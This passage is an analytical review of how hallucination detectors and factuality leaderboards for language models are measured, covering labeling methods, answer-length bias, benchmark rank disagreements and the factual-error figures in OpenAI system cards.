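A detector doesn't normally use the labels, and the labeling method doesn't use the detector's scores, so any link between scores and labels must come from something in the question or answer that affects both. Length is the obvious candidate. Santilli and colleagues also mention rare words, which could make the model less certain and reduce the overlap with the stored answer.

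### Eight detectors under seven kinds of label

Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of eight hallucination detectors changed with the method used to label the answers. They tested the detectors on four sets of questions, using answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters each: Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral. They labeled the answers with seven methods, including ROUGE and a judge model.

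To decide which order to trust, they had four annotators label each of 450 answers. The judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1.0. These three methods also ranked the detectors in fairly similar orders, although they gave different AUROCs. This fits the theory if the methods' mistakes are few and mostly unrelated to the detectors' scores. However, all 450 answers came from one model, and the annotators only compared them with the stored answers, so a wrong stored answer would have misled both the annotators and the judge.

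The researchers also tested an answer's token or character count as a hallucination detector. These counts were competitive with real detectors under most of the string-matching and embedding labels, but they came last under the judge and AlignScore.

Sequence probability is one detector that benefits from length. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores and look less certain. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens. Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain why sequence probability ranked so highly in LM-Polygraph, an earlier comparison of detectors.

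### ROUGE labels against judge labels

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much individual detectors' results can change with the labels. The study tested six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to 11,602 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. For each question, the model wrote one answer with little randomness, then ten others with more variation for the detectors that need several. The researchers labeled the first answer twice, once by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

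These results are for Llama on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt. Length-normalized entropy measures the model's average uncertainty per token across several answers, and LogDet measures how spread out the hidden states of one answer are.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.825 (1st) | 0.632 (4th) |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 (2nd) | 0.686 (3rd) |
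| Semantic entropy | 0.778 (3rd) | 0.742 (1st) |
| Perplexity | 0.709 (4th) | 0.700 (2nd) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.521 (5th) | 0.605 (5th) |
| LogDet | 0.511 (6th) | 0.515 (6th) |

Kendall's tau between the judge and ROUGE rankings is only 0.33. Semantic entropy came first in all six combinations of model and question set under the judge, but in only one under ROUGE. The researchers had adapted eRank as a new detector, and it looked promising in their early tests with ROUGE.

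Answer length alone scored 0.834 with the ROUGE labels in the table's setting, higher than all six detectors. With the judge labels it scored 0.616 and would have ranked fifth of seven. On Llama, eRank and Eigenscore correlated strongly with length, at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy. But length can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity had the strongest correlation with length on Llama, 0.84, and its AUROC hardly changed between the two sets of labels.

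Making the answers more uniform brought the two rankings closer together. When the researchers put five sample answers in the prompt, tau on the same questions rose to 0.73, and perplexity came first under both kinds of label.

The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, AUROC with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Repetition lowers ROUGE-L precision, so more of the long correct answers fall below the cut-off and are labelled as hallucinated.

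### How large was the drop?

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports that some detectors' performance dropped by up to 45.9% under judge labels. This figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That drop is 31.5% of the starting value. The researchers got 45.9% by dividing the drop by the final value, although another table in the paper divides by the starting value. Both the August 2025 preprint and the version published at EMNLP that November give 45.9%.

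Neither percentage describes the change well, because guessing already achieves an AUROC of 0.5. Measured against that baseline, perplexity's lead fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters, which is a larger drop than the headline figure suggests.

That drop was also the largest of 36 comparisons. AUROC fell in 28 of them and rose in eight, so the paper's conclusion that all methods show steep drops is too strong. The average fall was 0.02 for Llama and 0.12 for Mistral. ROUGE had labeled as wrong most of the Mistral answers to NQ-Open that the judge labeled as correct, which left many more mislabeled answers to distort the result.

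The 0.852 is also odd because high perplexity should have been a poor sign of hallucination under ROUGE. On Mistral, longer answers tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.42, and ROUGE labels most long answers as hallucinated. The researchers may have treated low perplexity as the sign of hallucination in that test. None of the 72 AUROCs in their main table is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely beat guessing, which would be likely if they used whichever direction scored better each time. Someone using a detector without labels can't choose the direction this way. If the direction did change between the two kinds of label, 0.852 and 0.584 are scores for opposite uses of perplexity and can't be compared directly.

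### The human check

The evidence for the judge labels comes from a study in which three people labeled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Right answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |

The judge was clearly more accurate than ROUGE, but the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed. As with FaithBench, choosing disputed cases probably makes both methods look worse than they would on a random sample. The counts are a reason to prefer the judge, but they don't estimate how often either method is wrong in general. They also don't show how the detectors would rank under human labels, because the paper compares them using the judge's labels.

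Every labeler in this study counted refusals as hallucinations. This has little effect on the table of six detectors, because Llama refused only 4% of those questions. But when the prompt included sample answers, refusals made up about 27% of the answers the judge labeled as hallucinated. A detector's AUROC then depends partly on how it scores "I don't know". Semantic entropy can do badly here, because ten refusals in a row all have the same meaning and so get a score of 0.

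### Length as a real warning sign

Wrong answers tended to be longer in this experiment, even when the judge decided which answers were wrong. With sample answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten varied answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 across the three question sets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. So a detector that responds to length can be using a real sign of error as well as benefiting from bad labels.

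This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under judge labels, but the prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which leaves limited room for length to vary. *The Illusion of Progress* asked for an answer as brief as possible, and the models often ignored that instruction. The paper suggests that a model is more likely to follow such an instruction when it is confident. If so, length would be a sign of confidence only when the prompt asks for brevity.

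Another experiment in the paper supports this. With a prompt for concise answers, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones. With a prompt for long answers, the two had almost exactly the same average length, so length could hardly have been used to tell them apart. Accuracy was also lower with the prompt for long answers, at about 60% compared with 70%. The researchers conclude that writing more causes some errors, though longer answers may also give a judge more to object to.

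### Do judges have biases of their own?

Judge models are less sensitive to length than ROUGE, but other factors could still affect both their mistakes and a detector's scores. Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model as both judge and part of the detector. The detector P(True), for example, prompts a model to estimate how likely its own answer is to be right. If the same model is also the judge, it may rate a false answer as likely to be right and then mark it correct, so the detector's high confidence is counted as accurate. The judge is also given the stored answer, which should make this error less likely.

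Researchers seldom check for such problems. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automatic method to produce the labels, and only 14 of those 61 compared the method with human judgments.

Ilia and Aziz later came closest to replicating the two 2025 studies, using human labels as the standard. They had four small Llama and Qwen models each answer 100 questions from each of three datasets. A person labeled every answer, and they ranked seven detectors using those labels. They then repeated the ranking using labels from many automatic methods, including string matching at various cut-offs and two judge models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

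The table shows how the detector that ranked first under the human labels ranked under each method's automatic labels, averaged over the combinations of model and question set. F1 measures how closely a method's labels match the human labels.

| Quality of the automatic labels | Average rank of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | 1.7 |
| Medium (F1 from 0.3 to 0.7) | 3.1 |
| Bad (F1 below 0.3) | 4.4 |

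Ranking seven detectors at random would give each an average rank of 4, so the bad labels were no help in finding the best one. Labeling mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores only pull its AUROC toward 0.5, so they can't explain all the changes. On Qwen 7B's answers to TriviaQA, predictive entropy was the worst of the seven detectors, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its AUROC averaged 0.96 with the bad labels.

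The good labels distorted the rankings much less, but they weren't interchangeable. Ilia and Aziz found that labeling methods with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 could still differ considerably in how well they ranked the detectors. F1 doesn't show whether a method's mistakes fall on answers that a particular detector scores as likely hallucinations. On Llama 8B's TriviaQA answers, GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes seemed to penalize sequence probability more than those of ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1. That comparison rests on the few mistakes that good methods make in 100 answers, so it is only weak evidence that judges favor particular detectors. There is much stronger evidence that badly chosen string-matching labels do.

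Semantic entropy, which did well in *The Illusion of Progress*, wasn't the best detector in any of Ilia and Aziz's 12 combinations when judged against human labels, although they included several competitors that the earlier study had not. Even with good labels, the ranking of detectors varied with the model. On TriviaQA, semantic confidence, the share of a model's other answers that don't contradict the one it gave, was the worst detector for both Llama models and the best for both Qwen models.

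Many of the smaller differences in this study may be due to chance. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.11.

### Which faults the labels count

Labels also differ in what they count as a hallucination. An answer can be irrelevant, contradict itself or stop halfway, and a detector may respond to one of these faults but not to a false fact. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) separated the faults by starting with correct statements built from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and introducing one fault at a time.

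They tested three scores based on the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B. Matrix entropy is the logarithm of eRank, so the two rank answers in the same order when computed on the same hidden states. Hidden score is closely related to LogDet. Attention score measures how much each token attends to itself instead of to earlier text. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with questions on multiplication, history and counting pooled.

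| Fault | Matrix entropy | Hidden score | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Hedged answer | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Several contradictory answers | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If contradictory answers are labeled as hallucinations, matrix entropy looks excellent and the other two detectors look useless. The order reverses if unfinished answers are labeled as hallucinations. None of the three is much better than guessing at detecting false numbers, the clearest case of hallucination.

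Answer length may also affect these results. Yeats and colleagues made answers contradictory by repeating them with different numbers, which made them the longest answers, while the unfinished answers were the shortest. Matrix entropy was high for the contradictory answers and low for the unfinished ones, which fits the strong correlation between eRank and length that *The Illusion of Progress* reports.

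All three scores detected errors less well when the subjects were mixed. On multiplication alone, matrix entropy and hidden score both reached 0.92 for the largest numerical errors, but their typical values varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of copies in which they had changed the number slightly. Hidden score then reached 0.96 across all subjects, even for the smallest errors. The method needs a program that can find the exact answer in the text and generate plausible alternatives, which is harder for prose than for numbers.

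These results may overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers report the result from the best of the model's 32 layers for each test. They also gave the model template answers instead of having it generate its own, so its hidden states may differ from those during a real hallucination.

### When the test set gives the answer away

The way researchers build a test can create another shared cause. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detectors on six test sets. In four of the sets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A detector with a similar score may have learned only how the test's hallucinated answers are usually worded.

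In the other two sets, the prompt didn't contain the answers. On RAGTruth, which has human labels, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, two detectors reached 0.91, both of them classifiers trained on labeled hidden states. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench's labels come from an automatic judge. The classifiers were trained on some of those labels and tested on the rest, so they may have learned patterns in the judge's labeling along with real signs of hallucination. Testing them against human labels for the same answers could distinguish the two.

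*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), like *PARALLAX*, found that such detectors transfer badly. All the detectors performed close to random on data unlike the data used to develop them.

### Reversals that may be noise

Some reported reversals are too uncertain to need an explanation. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models and found that the detectors' rankings on the two models were nearly opposite, with a Spearman correlation of −0.80. With only four detectors, two unrelated rankings would be at least this opposed about one time in six.

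Mittal and Mittal labeled answers by exact match, with token F1 as a fallback. Of 200 TriviaQA answers per model, this rule accepted 12 from Llama and five from Qwen, which left little basis for comparing the detectors. Their confidence intervals overlapped on both models. Mittal and Mittal attribute the low accuracy to the models' size, but ROUGE accepted 59% of the TriviaQA answers from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The exact-match and F1 rule probably rejected many right answers from the smaller models because of their format.

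Mittal and Mittal did blame the labels for the detectors' low scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A different word-overlap rule marked about 60% of the answers correct, but they expected fewer than 30% to be. With these labels, all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Comparing the measured accuracy with published results is a quick way to catch labels this bad, and it would have raised doubts about their TriviaQA labels too.

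Ilia and Aziz recommend a more direct check, in which people label a small sample of the answers and researchers compare how the detectors rank under the human and automatic labels. They found that even 100 answers were enough to tell good labeling methods from bad ones. Including answer length as an extra detector takes almost no extra work and can expose a length bias before anyone labels by hand. On Mistral's NQ-Open answers, for example, length scored 0.934 with ROUGE labels, higher than any of the six real detectors, but 0.634 with judge labels.

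## Whether different measures rank models alike

An inaccurate hallucination rate can still help someone choose between two models, as long as it ranks the better one higher. Exact match stopped ranking models reliably once some systems answered in full sentences. Newer measures avoid that fault, but their rankings of which models hallucinate least also differ.

### Six kinds of metric

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six kinds of metric, ranging from word overlap to a judge model, which they call GPT-4 although it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They measured how well each metric agrees with existing labels on responses from two collections, Begin and HaluEval. They also applied the metrics to new answers from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, generated using five decoding methods. Nobody labeled the new answers by hand, so the study shows how the metrics differ over the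 37 models but not which metric scores them correctly.

In the main comparison with human labels, the judge averaged 0.74 and the consistency score from UniEval, a trained evaluator, averaged 0.50. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the judge's is a weighted F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by how common the label is) and UniEval's is the area under a precision-recall curve. An appendix gives weighted F1 for every metric.

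| Metric | How it works | Main comparison | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Picks one of five descriptions of the response | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | Combines the other five metrics | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Critic | Entailment classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| K-BERTScore | Compares embeddings of the response and the source | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Q² | Writes questions about the response and checks the answers against the source | 0.68 | 0.57 |
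| UniEval consistency | Trained evaluator | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Q² falls from third to fifth on the common scale. Its score of 0.57 may be unfairly low. On three of the five datasets it did worse than a program that flagged every response, so a better cut-off must have existed.

Some of the better scores come from metrics that flag almost every response, whether or not it is hallucinated. In the TopicalChat part of Begin, about 82% of the responses were hallucinated. UniEval's consistency score, K-BERTScore and the ensemble each flagged 3,804 of the 3,805 responses and got a weighted F1 of 0.74. The judge flagged 1,993 and scored lower, at 0.71. But a metric that flags every response gives every model a hallucination rate of 100%, so it can't rank them. The ensemble also flagged almost every response in a second set, so its average of 0.73 is hard to trust.

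The metrics also correlated weakly with each other, and on Begin the UniEval score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge. These correlations are weaker evidence about model rankings than they seem, because they compare scores for single answers. Suppose model A hallucinates in 20% of its answers and model B in 40%. Two judges each catch 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 20% of the answers without one, and their mistakes are independent. Their labels would correlate at only 0.23. But with 2,000 answers from each model, both judges would report about 30% for A and 40% for B, and would almost always rank the two models correctly. A metric can change the order of models when it makes more mistakes on some models than on others.

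### Larger models and cautious models

Whether larger models hallucinate less depends on the metric. By the judge's labels, larger models hallucinated less on both TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source texts. BERTScore and K-BERTScore showed no reliable effect of size on TruthfulQA, and Critic and UniEval's consistency score showed none on FaithDial. Kulkarni and colleagues write that only the judge's labels showed a consistent effect. Their own significance tests don't support this, since scores on ROUGE-L, Q² and two other metrics also differed between model sizes at the usual 5% threshold on both sets, though the tests don't show whether the larger models did better.

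Gemma, Google's family of small open models, often declined to answer. It scored badly on K-BERTScore, which compares an answer with a text, because "I don't know" resembles hardly any text, but it scored well with the judge and Critic. If a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement, the good scores are the correct ones for these answers.

Two of the five descriptions in the judge's prompt count as hallucination, though, and one of these is an answer that goes beyond the reference answers but is fully consistent with them. On TruthfulQA, a correct answer with a true remark added could therefore count as a hallucination, which would penalize models that give longer answers.

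The metrics agreed much more about decoding methods. Most showed less hallucination when the model favored its most probable words than when it sampled at random, though BERTScore and K-BERTScore did not on FaithDial.

### Four tests of the same 15 models

Google's FACTS suite consists of four tests, and Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for 15 models on all of them:

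- *Grounding* asks for long answers based on a document, and judge models check whether the document supports them. This is a test of faithfulness.
- *Parametric* has 2,104 short factual questions, which the model answers from memory. Wikipedia contains every answer, and the team kept only questions that a group of open models found difficult.
- *Search* gives the model a search tool for finding the answers.
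- *Multimodal* has about 1,500 questions about images.

A model's overall FACTS score is its average accuracy on the four tests. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8. The table shows five models, with their ranks among all 15.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) | 46.1% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% (1st) | 63.2% (2nd) | 63.9% (13th) | 46.9% (1st) |
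| Grok 4 | 54.7% (10th) | 58.6% (3rd) | 75.3% (3rd) | 25.7% (14th) |
| o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) | 39.9% (8th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) | 41.0% (6th) |

Spearman correlations between the tests, calculated from all 15 models' scores, are mostly low.

| | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
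| Parametric | | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Search | | | −0.10 |

With 15 models, a correlation coefficient has to exceed about 0.52 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only two of the six do, both narrowly. A model's rank for sticking to a document barely predicts its rank for answering with a search tool.

Chance explains some of the disagreement, since the accuracies on Grounding and Parametric have margins of error of roughly 2 points. The 15 models form 105 pairs, and these two tests rank 43 of the pairs in opposite orders. In 31 of the 43, the gap between the models is larger than the margin of error on both tests, so nearly a third of all pairs seem to reverse order between a test of faithfulness and a test of knowledge. The top spots were still split in March 2026, when, according to Doroshenko, GPT-5.2 led on Grounding and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on Search and Parametric.

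### Comparing leaderboards from different organizations

Comparisons between leaderboards should use the same models at the same settings. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy on AA-Omniscience with high reasoning effort and 47% with low. GPT-5.3 Codex fell between the two at 52%.

HalluHard and FACTS have five models in common. The HalluHard rates below (lower is better) are Fan and colleagues' averages without web search. The other columns show accuracy. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with HalluHard, where 1 means the same order from best to worst.

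| Model | HalluHard | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking on HalluHard) | 64.8% | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 61.8% | 29.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.9% | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Correlation with HalluHard | | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

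All four tests rank GPT-5 mini last, but they rank the top models differently. The coefficients depend heavily on individual results. They fall to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 if GPT-5's HalluHard rate without thinking (71.8%) replaces the one in the table. With only five models, even a coefficient of 0.9 could be due to chance.

HalluHard and AA-Omniscience differ far more in how they rank Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model of its generation. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's. On HalluHard its rate was 79.5%, the third highest of the 15 configurations without web search and well above GPT-5's. The larger Claude models had higher rates than Haiku on AA-Omniscience but lower rates on HalluHard.

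The two rates measure different behavior. Haiku's 28% on AA-Omniscience means that when it couldn't give the full answer, it usually declined or was partly right. HalluHard mostly counts unsupported claims in long answers. Fan and colleagues found that models abstain much less in long answers than on short questions, so Haiku's tendency to decline probably did little to lower its HalluHard rate.

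Faithfulness tests from different organizations agree to some extent on how they rank models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the first two places on FACTS Grounding. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) shows 12 selected models from the leaderboard for FaithJudge, the judge that sees other labeled summaries, and the same two models had the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Parametric, which tests knowledge, but 5 points lower on Grounding, and its hallucination rate on Vectara's new leaderboard was 13.6%.

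Measures that rank models in a similar order can still report very different hallucination rates. GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of summaries on Vectara's old leaderboard and in 15.9% of responses on FaithJudge's. The two leaderboards differ in their tasks as well as their labeling methods, because Tamber and colleagues included question answering and writing from data, along with summaries, in the FaithJudge leaderboard.

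### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two rankings can differ because the tests measure different things, because they measure the same thing with different errors, or because the gap between the models is within sampling noise. Checking for noise first makes sense because it requires no new labels.

The simplest check is to compare the gap between two models' scores with its margin of error. The rates on the FaithJudge poster all correspond to whole numbers out of 511. If that was the number of responses, Flash produced 32 hallucinations and Pro produced 34. On FACTS Grounding, Pro beat Flash by 4.3 points, which is more than the margin of error. The two results don't really conflict, since FaithJudge barely distinguishes the models.

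Resampling the test data can show how uncertain a whole ranking is. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition between hallucination detectors for models that process images. The organizers recalculated the ranking on 25,000 random resamples of the test data. The top English-language team had an average rank of 2.9, but its 95% interval ran from 1st to 10th. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined eight datasets and found that results also varied severely with the wording of the prompt, an effect that resampling doesn't measure.

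If the gap is too large to be noise, the next step is to have people label a sample of the same answers from each model, using one definition. If the disagreement disappears, labeling mistakes caused it. Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment with InstructGPT worked this way. The sample should include every model because the judge's false alarms could change the ranking if they are concentrated on a few models. In the FACTS Multimodal test, for example, the judge caught 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but only 63% of its flags were right, so it flagged nearly a quarter more than people did.

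The Multimodal test's judge gives two verdicts on each answer, one on whether it covers the essential facts and one on whether it contradicts the image, the stored facts or common knowledge. Comparing them shows how much the definition matters when the answers and the judge stay the same. Across the 15 models, rankings based on the two verdicts correlate at only 0.48. GPT-5 mini had the lowest share of answers with contradictions, at 34.9%, but came eighth on coverage. Gemini 3 Pro came first on coverage and sixth on contradictions. A count of hallucinations would use the contradiction verdict, but the published accuracy requires an answer to pass both.

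When two tests use different questions, researchers can examine how scores correlate across many tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) borrowed this approach from the social sciences in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. If tests measure what their names suggest, two tests of the same concept, even in different formats, should rank models more alike than two tests of different concepts. The team ran 53 models on 56 tests of capabilities and safety, excluded tests with unreliable or nearly identical scores, and analyzed the remaining 48.

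Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and found that sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. When they grouped the formats only by whether they used a judge model, testing the same concept no longer predicted similar rankings. Two hallucination tests may therefore rank models similarly partly because both use a judge model.

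The method can also show that a test measures something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Similarly, a hallucination test that mainly measures knowledge should rank models more like knowledge tests than like other hallucination tests.

Applied to the disagreements described so far, these checks suggest the following causes.

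| Disagreement | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 beats GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience and loses on HalluHard | Different things measured | One rate rewards abstention, and the other depends on support for cited claims |
| o3 beats Claude Opus 4.5 on Parametric and loses on Grounding | Different things measured | The gap is about 26 points in each direction |
| InstructGPT does badly under exact match and well under human grading | Labeling mistakes | The answers are identical, and people accepted many that exact match rejected |
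| Gemma does badly under K-BERTScore and well under the judge | Labeling mistakes | K-BERTScore gives abstentions low scores, although they contain no false statement |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Opus 4.5 on FACTS Search and loses on HalluHard | Sampling noise | Sonnet's lead on Search is 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 |

Some of these causes overlap. The second row, for instance, is based on the assumption that the judges for Grounding aren't harsher on o3 than on other models. Only human labels for o3's answers could confirm this.

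### Where the measures agree

The closest agreement is between the public and private questions of one test, AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on the particular questions chosen, and that developers haven't gained much by training on the public ones. But both sets use the same scoring rule, so any fault in it would affect both.

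*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared an existing set of hallucination tests with newly generated questions. Both put 77.9% of 190 pairs of models in the same order, which is a Kendall's tau of about 0.56. On the new questions, counting abstentions as successes gave nearly the same ranking as excluding them (tau of 0.934), and the rates differed by 0.3 points on average.

That second result is probably because the models seldom had high rates of both errors and abstentions. If a model is wrong on 10% of questions and declines 3%, the two rates differ by only 0.3 points. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half of SimpleQA's questions, they would be 74% and 46%.

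Changing the judge can leave the order alone, too, as it did in *SynthDocBench*.

Models also rank similarly across HalluHard's four subjects. For the 15 configurations without web search, the rank correlations between subjects are between 0.72 and 0.96, even though coding uses a different judging procedure and counts whole responses instead of claims. But the configurations range from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any sensible test will separate models that far apart. Among the six configurations with the lowest average hallucination rates, the correlation between medical guidelines and coding drops from 0.72 to −0.09.

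Part of that drop is noise, since four of the six are within about 2 points of one another on medical guidelines, but some of it is real. GPT-5.2 without thinking had a rate 13 points lower than Opus on medical guidelines but 11 points higher on coding. Averages can hide such differences. Across the 12 hardest settings of *HalluWorld* (2026), a test based on simulated worlds, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, both with thinking, yet each model had the lower rate in six of the settings.

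## What a claim of reduced fabrication shows

When developers announce that a new model makes fewer false statements, the evidence is usually in its system card, a report on safety tests published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of false claims than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and a 78% lower share of answers with at least one major error. It reports reductions of 26% and 44% for the faster gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o.

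The prompts were typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims and looked for errors. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the card, and the last follows from them.

| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
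| False claims, out of all claims | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| False claims per answer | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The reductions differ partly because gpt-5-main makes fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o. It makes 38% fewer false claims per answer, while the share of its claims that are false is 26% lower. The two rates also count different errors, since the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate includes only major ones. An answer with several major errors counts until all of them are gone, so the answer rate would normally fall by less than the number of errors. It fell by more, so major errors probably declined faster than minor ones.

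The third row shows that the number of correct claims also fell. On average, gpt-5-main made 0.9 fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o and only 0.4 fewer false ones. That is still better than cutting GPT-4o's answers to the same length at random, which would have removed about 1.1 correct claims and 0.2 false ones. The result was better for gpt-5-thinking, which made 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer false ones.

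### The same models on other tests

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On SimpleQA without web access, o3 answered 54% of questions correctly and 46% wrongly, while gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly. Wrong answers fell by 6 percentage points, a relative drop of only 13%. About 5 of those points came from declining to answer and 1 from more correct answers.

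OpenAI also tested long answers, using prompts from LongFact and FActScore, with o3 as the grader. On FActScore's biographies without browsing, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were false, compared with 24.2% of o3's, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The two models answer about equally many SimpleQA questions correctly, so gpt-5-thinking probably did better here by leaving out uncertain details. But the faster model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the same biographies (6.9% false claims against 5.6%), so OpenAI's claim about it holds for ChatGPT prompts with browsing but not for biographies without it.

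Search alone can reduce the hallucination rate as much as a new model does. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, o3's rate on the biographies is 5.7%, which is 76% lower than without browsing.

### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

OpenAI has changed its tests and its baselines since then. The table lists its later claims about factual errors.

| Model and baseline | Prompts | Measure | Reported change |
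|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, against its predecessors | Typical ChatGPT prompts | False claims, and answers with a major error | "on par with (or slightly better)" |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, against GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes prompts, such as medicine, law and finance | Hallucinated claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, against GPT-5.3 Instant | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Inaccurate claims | 37.3% fewer |
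| GPT-5.6 Sol, against GPT-5.5 | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Any factual error, and the flagged error | "slightly fewer" errors, flagged error "significantly less often" |
| GPT-6 Astra, against GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations that users had flagged for errors | Any factual error, and the flagged error | "substantially fewer" errors, flagged error "significantly less likely" |

Rates from different system cards aren't comparable, even for the same model. The cautious wording about GPT-5.2 comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which again used a grading model with web access. AIgazine reports the rates as 0.8% of claims for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-5 Thinking at 4.5%. Over the same period, GPT-5 Thinking's rate for answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI must have changed the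 prompts, the grader or the version of the model. GPT-5.2's 0.8% is 82% lower than the older GPT-5 figure, but only 27% lower than the newer one.

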